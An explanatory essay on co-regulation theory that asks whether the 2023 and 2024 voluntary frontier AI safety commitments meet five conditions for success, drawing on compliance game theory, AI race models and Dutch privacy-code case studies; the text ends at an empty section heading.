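# Conditions for successful co-regulation and whether voluntary AI safety commitments meet them

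## Co-regulation, voluntary AI commitments and the five conditions

In co-regulation, an industry and a public authority work together to make or enforce rules. The authority approves the rules and can act on breaches. Governments have used versions of co-regulation for securities trading, nuclear safety, broadcasting and personal data, partly to save public money and partly because firms know their own business better than officials do.

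Since 2023, frontier AI developers, the companies that train some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made a series of voluntary public safety commitments with government involvement. No law requires a company to make these commitments, and they are not legally binding in themselves. They resemble co-regulation in some ways and ordinary self-regulation in others. The difference matters because research suggests that co-regulation succeeds only under particular conditions.

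### Four questions that separate the forms of regulation

Forms of regulation differ in who writes the rules, who approves them, who checks that firms follow them, and who punishes breaches. In regulation by command, a public body does all four. For example, an environmental agency sets a limit on chimney emissions, sends inspectors to measure the smoke, and fines owners who exceed the limit. In self-regulation, an industry or a single firm writes and polices its own rules, and no public authority approves or enforces them. Penalties tend to be mild. A voluntary trade association in the United States can do little more than name or expel an offender, a weakness that Balleisen and Eisner (2009), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Co-Regulation*, trace to antitrust law.

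Co-regulation divides the four jobs between government and industry. Hirsch (2013), in *Going Dutch*, describes a scheme shared by three privacy bills in the United States Congress and a 2012 White House policy paper. Congress would pass broadly worded privacy requirements. Companies in each sector, perhaps together with consumer groups, would draft a detailed code applying the requirements to their business and submit it to a regulator. Once the regulator approved the code, any firm that followed it would count as complying with the law, a protection that lawyers call a safe harbour. A firm that signed up and then broke the code would face public enforcement. Hirsch considers this neither direct regulation, because industry drafts the details, nor self-regulation, because legislators set the baseline and an agency has to agree that the code meets it.

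Sometimes a private body stands between the firms and the authority, as in the Dutch system for protecting children from harmful television. *Towards a Future-Proof Framework for the Protection of Minors in European Audiovisual Media* (de Cock Buning, 2014) used this system as a model for the internet. De Cock Buning chaired the Dutch Media Authority at the time, so hers is a supervisor's view. Broadcasters rate their programmes by age and content under the Kijkwijzer scheme, which a private organisation runs and a public regulator oversees by supervising that organisation. The same ratings appear on DVDs and at cinema entrances, but no public authority supervises how shops and cinemas apply them, and de Cock Buning regards that half of the system as self-regulation in practice. Researchers found staff there failing to check customers' ages, although the ratings themselves were mostly right.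 This suggests that public supervision helps but doesn't establish it, since shop counters involve far more people than television channels do.

| | Who writes the rule | Who approves it | Who checks it | Who punishes a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation by command | Government | Government | Government | Government |
| Co-regulation | Industry, often with government or consumer groups | A public authority | An industry body, an auditor or the authority | The industry body, with the authority behind it |
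| Self-regulation | Industry or the firm | Industry or the firm | Industry or the firm | Industry, by publicity or expulsion, or nobody |
| Voluntary AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 | Companies and governments for the headline promises, each company for the details | No public authority | The company, and any outsider it invites | Nobody under the commitments themselves |

Rubinstein (2018) observes in *The Future of Self-Regulation is Co-Regulation* that regulatory theory has long placed command and self-regulation at two ends of a continuum, with most schemes somewhere in the middle. Practitioners disagree about the labels too. In *Will industry self-regulation be privacy's way forward*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a representative of an industry programme that refers uncooperative firms to regulators declined to call it co-regulation,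 because no regulator had helped to develop its codes. She based her answer on the first question, about who writes the codes, while Hirsch puts more weight on the second and fourth.

Even purely voluntary promises can carry a public penalty, because the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can treat a company's failure to follow a code it has publicly adopted as deception. Rubinstein and Hirsch (2012), in *Multistakeholder Process To Develop Consumer Data Privacy Codes of Conduct*, pointed out that only firms that sign a code expose themselves to this enforcement. A firm that never signs may still benefit if the code improves the whole industry's public standing, which is the problem of free riding. By the same logic, an AI developer runs less legal risk with a vague promise than with a precise one.

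### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models and to encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Finally, they agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, fund research on harms to society, and build systems that help with large social problems.

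Where the voluntary commitments concerned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. The companies intended the commitments as an interim measure, to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments followed on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen companies signed, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Seoul text is narrower but more demanding than its predecessor. Each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

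A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. One such capability is helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer sets a threshold, a description or test result at which it would consider the risk intolerable without further precautions. It tests each new model at intervals. If a model comes close to the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards listed in the framework, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on the model's answers. At Seoul the companies also said they would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Anthropic had published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

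The Seoul signatories kept some discretion over disclosure. They promised transparency about how they carried out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risks and checking adherence.

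The developer chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the test, reads the result and decides what follows. In the best-known form of meta-regulation, a business develops its own rules and "then submits its approach to the regulator for approval", as *What is meta-regulation* puts it. Under the Seoul commitments, a developer writes its own safety framework but need not submit it to a regulator for approval. This approval matters because giving firms too much influence over the design of a scheme risks lower standards, according to the UK Government's *Designing self- and co-regulation initiatives*, a review of evidence from many sectors. The review also reports that firms bring valuable expertise to the design and join more readily when they help with it.

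Governments convened the companies and helped write both the 2023 and 2024 commitments, which might count as co-regulation if the only test is whether officials helped write the rules. Hirsch's description also requires a baseline law and an agency that must agree, and the commitments had neither. They were therefore self-regulation with government involvement when the companies made them. Among later instruments, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is backed by a statute, whereas the White House accord of September 2026 is again voluntary.

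### The five conditions

Regulator expertise means that public officials know enough about the technology to judge what firms tell them and to negotiate on substance. Without it, they have to take the industry's word.

Mutual trust exists when each side expects the other to use what it learns fairly and to keep its word. Firms have little reason to admit a problem to an official they expect to use every admission against them.

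The information flow condition requires that facts about risks, practices and failures reach the people who judge them in a form they can check and early enough to act on. Even accurate reports fail this condition if they arrive too late.

Independence requires that those who set, check or enforce the rules do not depend on the firms they judge, since dependence gives them a reason to be lenient. Few people buying a house would let the seller choose and pay the surveyor, because sellers would soon stop hiring a surveyor who kept finding damp.

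A credible sanction is a penalty that a firm expects to face if it breaks a promise, and that would leave it worse off than keeping the promise. If parking costs ten pounds, a driver will risk a five-pound fine, and will also risk a fifty-pound fine if no warden ever checks.

These conditions can conflict. When the same people from a firm and an agency deal with each other for years, trust grows, but so does the risk of capture, in which the agency's staff come to see matters as the firm does. De Cock Buning, drawing on work by the Dutch researcher Van der Voort, places that risk above all with the employees who act as go-betweens. Expertise presents a similar difficulty. A common argument for co-regulation is that legislators understand a fast-moving technology less well than the firms do, yet the public side needs much of that understanding to supervise the arrangement. The case for co-regulation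 is therefore strongest where the first condition is hardest to meet.

### Where the list comes from

The five are a synthesis. The main lists in the literature overlap with them to a large extent, but none contains exactly these five.

The earliest of those lists gives five vantage points on self-regulation rather than conditions. It comes from *Industry self-regulation*, in which Gunningham and Rees (1997) argued that economists had ignored self-regulation and that regulatory theorists had dismissed it too early. Three of the vantage points concern the industry's own institutions: bodies that mediate between firms and the wider society, a shared "industrial morality", and ways of building responsibility into organisations. The other two are outside pressure and the roles of the state and third parties. Among the five conditions, independence and credible sanctions are closest to these last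 two, and none corresponds directly to industrial morality.

Balleisen and Eisner come closest to the five conditions, covering all but mutual trust. Writing just after the 2008 financial crisis, they argued that the trouble often lay less in self-regulation itself than in a failure to embed it in public oversight. In their account, private regulators need real commitment to the purpose of the rules, autonomy and adequate resources. Public overseers need accurate information and enough expertise and capacity to assess what the private side does, and the private side must face a credible threat that the state will take over. Their checklist for policymakers uses different categories, namely firms' concern for their reputation, the value of flexibility, the capacity and autonomy of the private regulator, transparency and accountability.

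The failure they examine most closely is the Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, under which the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks with their own computer models. Bear Stearns assessed its risks regularly but never tested what a sharp fall in house prices would do to its mortgage investments. Seven inspectors oversaw banks with more than $4 trillion in combined assets. The regulator's staff saw hints of trouble but did not press the banks. The case is weaker evidence for any one condition than it looks, because capacity, reporting and enforcement all failed together, and nobody can say which failure caused the harm. The wider literature has the same problem. The British government's review warns that most schemes combine several design elements, which makes the effect of any one hard to isolate.

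De Cock Buning proposed seven conditions for a European system of age ratings: tools that are cheap and easy to use, allowance for cultural differences between countries, as much overlap as possible between public and private interests, a legal framework that protects freedom of expression, checks and balances that include sanctions and backstop powers for a public authority, adherence to general principles of good regulation, and frequent evaluation. The first two apply more to television ratings than to co-regulation in general. Independence and transparency are among her general principles, but expertise and trust appear only as components of those principles.

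The privacy literature starts from the failure of voluntary codes. *Privacy and Regulatory Innovation* describes critics who say these codes implement the accepted principles of data protection only weakly or incompletely. Rubinstein's later chapter accepts that verdict and proposes that industry keep considerable freedom to shape the guidelines, that consumer groups take part, and that government set default requirements and keep its powers of approval and enforcement.

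Sanctions have the broadest support across these lists. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an overview by a researcher in the field, puts a direct way of sanctioning firms first among the marks of an effective industry programme, ahead of impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. But authors often group sanctions, which fall on the firm that broke its commitment, with the threat of stricter law if voluntary action falls short. That threat applies to the whole industry, so a single firm may hope that the others will behave well enough to prevent the law. Rubinstein and Hirsch read the history of American privacy codes as evidence that the threat matters, because firms were far more willing to write and adopt codes when stricter regulation looked likely, but this does not settle whether firms keep the commitments they make.

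Of the five conditions, mutual trust has the least support. The Regulatory Review's *Outcome-Based Cooperative Regulation* includes it among eight ingredients of cooperation, and de Cock Buning reports that private partners may hold back information for fear that the authority will use it against them. Trust may well be necessary for candour, but it did not produce many new rules in the Common Sense Initiative, which the US Environmental Protection Agency ran from 1994 to 1998. Committees of companies, environmental groups, unions and officials sought consensus on cheaper and cleaner rules. Summarising the evaluations, Rubinstein and Hirsch report that the initiative's main achievements were better relationships and progress in building trust, and that it had completed only five projects after four years.

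Other authors add conditions that the five leave out. The most important is a legal baseline. Hirsch recommended that Congress pass a baseline privacy statute, and both Rubinstein and de Cock Buning want public requirements behind the industry's rules. Without such requirements, a regulator has no standard for approving a code, so a baseline may be better seen as part of the definition of co-regulation than as a sixth condition for its success. Public participation does add to the five. Hirsch recommended including input from people outside the industry, and Rubinstein and Hirsch argued for technical help and travel money so that smaller groups could take part on equal terms.

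Mascini's literature review, *What should governments take into account when they consider to involve private parties in regulation?*, found that self-regulation works better in smaller and more homogeneous sectors whose members have an evident interest in fixing the problem. Rubinstein and Hirsch cite a related list of conditions that the law professor Philip Harter drew up in 1982 for rules that agencies negotiate with interested parties. Harter wanted a balance of power, probably no more than fifteen parties, issues ripe for decision, something for each side to gain, no conflict over fundamental values, and several topics at once so that the parties could trade concessions. Frontier AI only partly fits this list. It has few developers, but the science of measuring dangerous capabilities is young, and some disputes, such as whether to build a given system at all, come close to fundamental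 values.

AI commitments may meet each of the five conditions fully, partly or not at all, and many cases will fall in the middle. For example, an outside evaluator who tests a model before release is only partly independent if the developer selected the evaluator and can refuse to invite them again. Two of the conditions, regulator expertise and mutual trust, require a public body with a part to play. Where no such body can approve a framework or act on a breach, the arrangement may not be co-regulation at all, and its record is then likely to resemble that of voluntary industry codes more than that of schemes backed by a regulator.

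## Theoretical models of when firms keep negotiated promises

Economists and legal scholars have built formal models of the bargain between a firm and a regulator, in which the firm compares the cost of keeping a promise with what it could lose by breaking it. Real companies are less methodical, but the models express trust, detection and sanctions in common units of money and probability. Researchers can then ask how large a sanction has to be and when trust can replace it.

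### Responsive regulation

The best-known theory of how regulators should combine trust and sanctions is responsive regulation. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) took up an old dispute over whether firms obey only under threat or whether persuasion works better. They advised regulators to use a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat, in which the regulator begins with persuasion, switches to punishment if the firm takes advantage, and goes back to persuasion once the firm complies.

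The political scientist John Scholz modeled regulation as a game between a factory owner and an agency. The factory emits sulphur, and its owner can either evade the rules or make a real effort to clean up. The agency can be flexible and overlook technical violations, or it can enforce every rule to the letter.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm makes a real effort | Firm pays $2 million, 100 tons removed | Firm pays $4 million, 125 tons removed |
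| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million, 50 tons removed | Firm pays $3 million, 75 tons removed |

In a single encounter, evasion saves the firm $1 million whatever the agency does, and strict enforcement removes another 25 tons whatever the firm does. If each side follows its own interest, the firm pays $3 million to remove 75 tons. If both cooperated, it would pay $2 million to remove 100 tons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both end up worse off if both defect than if both cooperate.

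A firm has less reason to evade if it expects to deal with the agency again. Suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat and the firm evades once. The firm saves $1 million now, but in the next round it has to pay $4 million instead of $2 million to win back the agency's cooperation. Evasion is worthwhile only if the firm thinks another round is less than 50% likely. The threshold is the same for a firm that never stops evading.

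The firm has to trust the agency because of the $4 million outcome. In Scholz's example, a firm develops a cleaner production method, and the agency later insists that it also install the legally required scrubber. A firm that expects this won't develop the new method. The agency takes a risk too, because a firm may use the flexibility to pollute more.

Braithwaite had reached the same advice through interviews with executives and visits with inspectors. Some nursing homes agreed to costly improvements even where the regulator never prosecuted anyone, and their managers said they did so because it was the law or because residents would benefit. Such people resent an inspector who treats them as cheats, and may stop making an effort. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite Chester Bowles, who worked at the American price control office in the Second World War. From that experience, he estimated that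 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5% was credible. This is one official's impression, but it shows how a regulator could need to punish a few firms to keep most of them cooperating.

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange the sanctions in a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, then civil fines, criminal prosecution, temporary closure and finally permanent loss of the firm's licence. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, adds that the regulator should move back down the pyramid once the firm cooperates. The middle steps matter because a regulator with only one drastic power can rarely use it. A television station knows that an agency will let most offences pass if its only punishment is to take the station off the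 air.

The top of the pyramid matters because forgiveness limits what a firm can lose by cheating. In Scholz's game, a firm that cheats once and then submits to a round of punishment pays an extra $2 million in the second round. If cheating had saved it $3 million, it would cheat, take its punishment and cheat again. Scholz defines the game so that gains are never that large, but a real regulator can't rule them out. Escalation helps because each further refusal brings a heavier penalty. For offences so lucrative that no threat deters them, Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that the state take away the firm's licence instead of trying to deter it.

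They call a regulator with great powers and gentle habits a "benign big gun". The evidence that such regulators do better is thin. A study of 96 Australian agencies, co-written by Braithwaite, found a group that almost never used its enormous powers, but the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others. British water pollution inspectors managed with much weaker powers. They could threaten only tiny fines, so they bluffed by dwelling on the humiliation of a court appearance, a tactic that works only until a determined firm challenges it.

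Later writers have narrowed the theory. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) proposes that the strategy works only where the regulator has built the capacity to keep the law in line with what the regulated community thinks is right. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* rejects the benign big gun as a general theory, citing research that nonviolent resistance to regimes is twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle. Resistance to regimes differs greatly from business regulation, so this objection does little to weaken the theory's use there.

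A harder problem is that tit-for-tat relies on repeated dealings between regulator and firm, which also invite capture and bribery. To guard against both, Ayres and Braithwaite would bring in a third party, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. This third party would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

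### The threat of a law

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the bottom, followed by a form of co-regulation, then government rules with discretionary punishment, and finally government rules with automatic punishment. If an industry regulates itself badly, the government may move it up the pyramid.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, built an economic model of that risk. A regulator and a polluter negotiate a voluntary cut in pollution, and both know that legislation may follow if they fail to agree. With a single firm, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, but how much the firm cleans up depends on how likely the legislation is. If the probability is high enough, the deal may achieve as much as an ideal law would, though this isn't guaranteed.

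Suppose a pollution law would cost a firm $100 million and has a 20% chance of passing. The firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it judges a gamble by its average cost. Its expected loss without a deal is $20 million, so it will accept a voluntary burden of up to that amount if this prevents the law. If the chance of the law passing falls to 5%, the firm will accept only up to $5 million, even though the pollution is just as harmful.

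The threat of legislation can also fade after the firm has signed. Suppose the firm agreed to a burden of $15 million when the law had a 20% chance of passing, and the chance has since dropped to 5%. Breaking the promise now saves the firm $15 million but exposes it to an expected loss of only $5 million. This is a particular danger for promises meant to last until regulation arrives, such as the 2023 White House commitments.

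A deal is harder to reach when more firms are involved. In the invented example, suppose that ten identical firms each face the $100 million law, and that one firm's refusal to join would raise the chance of the law from zero to 2%. Refusing costs that firm an expected $2 million, so it will reject any agreement that would cost it more, even though all ten would gain from accepting costs of up to $20 million each. Segerson and Miceli found that this kind of free riding can make an agreement less likely. But free riding need not prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry under threat of an emissions tax and found that some firms still had reason to join and meet the target while others stayed out.

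These models assume that the threat of legislation is real. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary programmes because political opposition has already ruled out a tax. A voluntary agreement would then be a sign that the threat is weak. Checking whether a serious bill was under discussion when the firms signed can help show which account fits a given case.

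### Detection and the cost of breaking a promise

The threat of a law explains why a firm signs. Once it has signed, a risk-neutral firm keeps the promise if

cost of keeping the promise < chance of detection × penalty if detected.

The penalty covers everything the firm loses when others find out it broke the promise, including fines, lost customers and damage to its reputation. The cost of keeping the promise includes any profit the firm gives up by moving more slowly than its rivals.

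In another invented example, a safety test costs a company $20 million. If the company skips the test and is caught, it pays a $30 million fine and loses $40 million in business. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty is a quarter of $70 million, or $17.5 million, so the company skips the test. A 30% chance raises the expected penalty to $21 million, so the company runs it. Raising the fine to $45 million and leaving the chance of detection at 25% would increase the expected penalty by about as much.

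To detect a broken promise, someone has to show that the firm broke it, not just notice. A vague promise makes this difficult because the firm can offer its own reading of the words. Information flow therefore directly affects how strong a sanction is.

Firms can also gain by delaying. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a model by Langbein and Kerwin in which firms put off complying, even when compliance would be worth its cost, because they expect to negotiate a cheaper settlement later. Penalties that rise with each refusal remove the advantage of delaying.

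### A race between two AI developers

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) applies similar reasoning to AI. In its model, two developers race to dominate a market over about 100 rounds. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost 1 unit, or skips them and moves faster, at 1.5 times the careful speed in most of the examples. The two share a market worth 4 units a round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins 10,000 units, and if they finish together, each gets half. A developer that skips precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

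Precautions for the whole race cost 100 units, a hundredth of the prize, so the main drawback of safety is lost speed. If skipping precautions carries a 60% chance of disaster, each developer's average payoff per round is roughly as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is careless | 61 | 31 |

Both developers would prefer that both be careful rather than careless, but each does better by being careless, whatever the other does. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Scholz describes between a firm and an agency, except that a second company takes the agency's place.

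Han and colleagues model 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than work out the best strategy for themselves, and calculate how much of the time each strategy prevails. Without any rule, and at a speed advantage of 1.5, carelessness prevails when the chance of disaster is below about 78%. Yet the developers would be collectively better off if all of them were careful whenever that chance is above about 33%. Between those two thresholds, self-interest therefore leaves them worse off than if they had all been careful.

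The model then adds a stage before the race in which each developer can commit to taking precautions. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that refuses faces no penalty. A developer that commits and then breaks the commitment is slowed down as a penalty. In one version, its rival imposes the penalty and slows itself down too. In another, an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations imposes it.

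Developers can follow five strategies when rivals punish each other. Some commit and take the promised precautions but leave punishment to others. Some take precautions without committing. Cheats commit but skip precautions, and open risk-takers neither commit nor take precautions. Punishers commit, take precautions only if the rival also commits, and penalise cheats. When an institution punishes instead, the punisher strategy is removed and the other four remain.

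| Chance that carelessness ends in disaster | Best for the developers together | No rule | Sanctions on all carelessness | Sanctions only on broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 33% | Careless | Careless | Too much caution where punishment is cheap and effective | Careless, without committing |
| About 33% to 78% | Careful | Careless | Often careless where punishing is costly | Mostly careful, with some cheats where punishing is costly |
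| Above about 78% | Careful | Careful | Careful | Careful |

Sanctioned commitments work better than no rule in the middle band of risk, and better than sanctions on everyone in two situations. At low risk, they don't penalize firms that take risks openly. In the lower part of the middle band, they lead to less carelessness at most of the punishment strengths that Han and colleagues tried. Nearer the top of that band, both kinds of sanction work.

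Commitments help in the middle band because punishers drop their own precautions when a rival won't commit. At a 60% chance of disaster, a developer that refuses to commit earns 31 against a careless rival, instead of the 61 it could have earned against a careful one. Two developers that commit and keep their word earn 51 each, less anything they give up to commit. Cheating remains tempting, so the sanction has to hurt the cheat more than the punisher. When the sanction is effective and slows the punisher only a little, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. If the punisher loses a full unit of speed, it stops, and some cheats survive.

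Han and colleagues say that a voluntary approach needs enforcement by peers or an institution. Their result therefore does not support commitments without sanctions, such as those AI companies made in 2023 and 2024.

The claim that sanctions on everyone cause too much caution depends largely on how the model measures social welfare, which includes only the developers' own gains and losses. A disaster ruins the careless developer and harms nobody else, so carelessness is the better choice in the model even at a 30% chance of disaster. Ignoring harm to outsiders may be reasonable for a product that fails in the market, but not for an AI model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Counting that harm would shrink the low-risk band and substantially weaken the case for letting developers opt out.

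### Regulators who need watching too

Han and colleagues assume that the institution does its job. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) instead give regulators interests of their own. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to build it safely, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules properly. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt AI.

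In the basic version, a developer gains from complying only if the extra cost of safety is less than the fine multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce. This is the compliance inequality again, with enforcement by regulators in place of detection. Alalawi and colleagues mostly set the cost of safety at 0.5 and the fine at 1.5. With these values, more than a third of regulators must enforce for a developer to gain from complying, even if every user adopts AI.

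In a model where a regulator receives the same funding whether or not it enforces the rules, enforcement costs it money and brings no return. Regulators gradually start cutting corners and developers start building unsafe systems, however large the official fine. Users then stop adopting AI if unsafe systems would leave them worse off.

One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This helps, but it can set off a cycle. Once enforcement makes developers safe, regulators have nobody left to catch, so they stop funding enforcement and unsafe development returns.

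The other remedy makes users' trust depend on the regulator's public record. Users reject AI systems if the regulator is known for lax enforcement, and a lax regulator loses its funding. If funding is worth 4 units and enforcement costs 0.5, the regulator gains from enforcing once more than one in eight users are willing to adopt AI under a good regulator, even if every developer already complies. Trust, enforcement and safe development can then support one another.

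This second remedy fails when enforcement is expensive. If enforcement costs 5 units and the funding is still 4, a regulator loses money by enforcing against an industry that already complies, even if every user adopts AI. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for the most advanced systems, since testing them takes expensive hardware and scarce specialists. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI. A regulator's expertise therefore affects whether it enforces at all, as well as how well it negotiates.

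Users also need a way to tell which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) extends the model with commentators who can investigate developers or act as watchdogs over regulators. A more basic problem is that Alalawi and colleagues' model assumes that the people harmed by unsafe AI are its users. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has little reason to give it up because it might help a stranger attack a power station. Developers who want to keep users' trust are therefore likely to have more reason to fix unreliable answers than to reduce the severe risks that safety frameworks address.

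### Where frontier AI strains the assumptions

The small number of frontier developers fits the models' conditions for keeping promises fairly well. A firm in a small group can see that its refusal may lead to a law, and outsiders have fewer companies to watch. This advantage disappears if new competitors can enter easily. In Han and colleagues' model, self-interest keeps developers careful when disaster is very likely, but this high-risk band disappears as more developers join the race.

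Uncertainty about harm is a more serious difficulty. Han and colleagues present it as a reason to prefer voluntary commitments, because a regulator that doesn't know the risk can't tell which careless developers to punish, whereas under voluntary commitments developers sort themselves. But the developers in the model learn by copying whoever has done well, which works if the population runs many races and careless developers sometimes fail. Developers can't learn this way about a catastrophe that has never happened, and they may copy a company that has only been lucky so far.

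Foreign competitors weaken both the threat and the sanction. A national law may leave them free to move faster, which puts domestic firms that keep their promises at a greater disadvantage. Han and colleagues conclude that the sanctioning institution would probably have to be international. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out competition between regulatory blocs, companies that relocate to escape burdensome rules, and much of the race between developers.

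The gains from being first may be larger than any fine. Suppose skipping a safety test raises a company's chance of winning a $50 billion market by five percentage points, for an expected gain of $2.5 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion to deter the company. A legislature could write such a penalty into law, but a court or regulator might hesitate to impose it, much as the broadcasting regulator hesitates to close a station.

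Han and colleagues' model avoids this problem because its sanction slows the cheating firm down. The firm then loses its lead, so the penalty grows with the value of that lead. The nearest real equivalents would be orders to delay a release or suspend work on an AI model, which are closer to the upper levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid than to a fine. Such orders would work only if rivals could not use the delay to cheat in turn.

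### Cooperation without fines

Repeated dealing and reputation might sustain cooperation without fines. AI developers release new models often, and they deal with the same customers, governments and investors each time. Cavaliere (1999), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, modelled a monopolist whose products may not be as clean as it claims. The firm lets quality fall in a single round of sales, but when the game repeats, it can have reason to keep quality up to build a reputation. Executives may also care about reputation for its own sake. Braithwaite and Brent Fisse conducted interviews at large companies after public scandals and found that serious damage to profits was uncommon, but that the executives still cared deeply about the bad publicity.

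This is a good reason to include reputation in the penalty, as the compliance inequality does, but reputation has limits. Customers can respond only to what they observe. They notice a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but they can't see whether the company has secured its model weights or run a promised test for dangerous capabilities. Reputation also deters cheating only if future dealings matter more to the company than the present gain. A company that believes the next model will decide the race may care little about its reputation afterwards, just as Scholz's factory owner cheats when another round looks unlikely. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between users and developers, still leaves a role for public enforcement, because weak punishment can let unsafe strategies persist or even dominate.

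If these models are roughly right, reputation should be enough to enforce promises that are easy to keep and check, such as publishing a document by a certain date. Promises to delay a profitable model, or to spend heavily on precautions that outsiders can't see, should be the first to fail when competition increases, unless someone can check them and impose a sanction that takes away the company's lead.

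## Case studies from data protection, nuclear power and aircraft certification

The compliance inequality depends on quantities that regulators can rarely measure, such as the chance of catching a firm that breaks its commitments. Case studies record what firms told officials, who checked, and what happened to firms that cheated, though they don't measure those quantities either. Dutch industries have negotiated privacy codes with a public authority since 1989. American nuclear operators have inspected one another since the accident at Three Mile Island, under the oversight of a federal regulator. American aviation authorities let Boeing's own employees approve much of the 737 MAX for certification, and two of the planes then crashed within five months.

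### How the Dutch codes work

The Dutch parliament passed its first data protection law in 1989 and replaced it in 2000 to carry out a European directive. Both laws used broad terms. For example, a company could use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one it had collected them for, but neither law specified whether a bank could use its customers' financial details to sell them insurance. The data protection authority had no power to fill such gaps with binding regulations, but each industry could fill them for itself by drafting a code of conduct.

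The government had first planned a stricter system of official rules and licences for particular uses of data. Hirsch gives four reasons why it dropped this plan. The authority was too small to write rules for every sector, deregulation was popular, and officials expected industries to update codes faster than a ministry could update rules. The fourth reason was a habit of consensus, often traced to the centuries in which Dutch villages had to cooperate to keep out the sea. The government had also negotiated covenants with polluting industries by consensus.

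A trade association usually wrote the code and submitted it to the authority, which had to decide whether the association represented its sector and whether the code applied the law correctly. Approval lasted five years and gave firms that followed the code the same kind of safe harbour that the American bills later proposed. Courts could still interpret the law differently, but in practice they often borrowed from the codes. In 2007 a court considered whether an investigator had invaded a man's privacy by driving past his home every three hours for four days. It consulted the observation rules in the private investigators' code and found that the investigator had followed them.

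The industry and the authority negotiated a code before the industry applied for approval, because once it applied, the authority had thirteen weeks to reach a draft decision and six months to reach a final one. The formal stage could then be quick. According to the College bescherming persoonsgegevens (2004), as the authority was then called, the private investigators' association applied on 16 October 2003, and the official gazette published the approved code less than three months later. Peter Hustinx, a former chair of the authority, said that some codes took ten or twenty meetings over three or four years. The banks needed five years, perhaps because they had begun by presenting a finished code at a public meeting instead of discussing their ideas with the authority first.

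By 2013 the authority had approved codes for about twenty sectors, including insurance, medical research and direct marketing. Hirsch studied five of them in depth and conducted 26 interviews in the spring of 2010. The authority let him meet only one serving commissioner, so he relied on five former employees for most of the authority's side. He also spoke to ten industry representatives, several academics and a few privacy advocates. Most of the people who described the negotiations had taken part in them, so they knew them well but also had a reason to think the effort worthwhile.

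### Why firms took part

Legal clarity was one of the two main reasons companies gave for spending years on a code. One lawyer compared working under the statute alone to "feeling our way in the dark", and large firms that handled a lot of personal data wanted to know what the authority would accept. In talks with the banks, for instance, officials confirmed that they could warn one another about fraudulent customers as long as only the banks' security staff saw the information.

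The second reason was to forestall stricter laws. The trade information bureaus, which sell credit ratings and help creditors trace debtors, saw public support growing for legislation aimed at their business and hoped that a code would make it unnecessary. Direct marketers faced a law that would have required people's consent before sending them advertising mail, so they set up a system that let people opt out.

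Segerson and Miceli's model covers the second reason but not the first, which applies when a law already exists and firms value certainty about what it requires. Hirsch concluded that a baseline statute may well be essential, because companies have much less to gain from drafting detailed rules without one. He doubted that the White House could persuade American firms to negotiate privacy codes without a law, as its 2012 paper proposed. The AI commitments of 2023 and 2024 were also made without a statute, so they offered companies no legal certainty in return for precise promises.

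### What negotiation revealed, and what it missed

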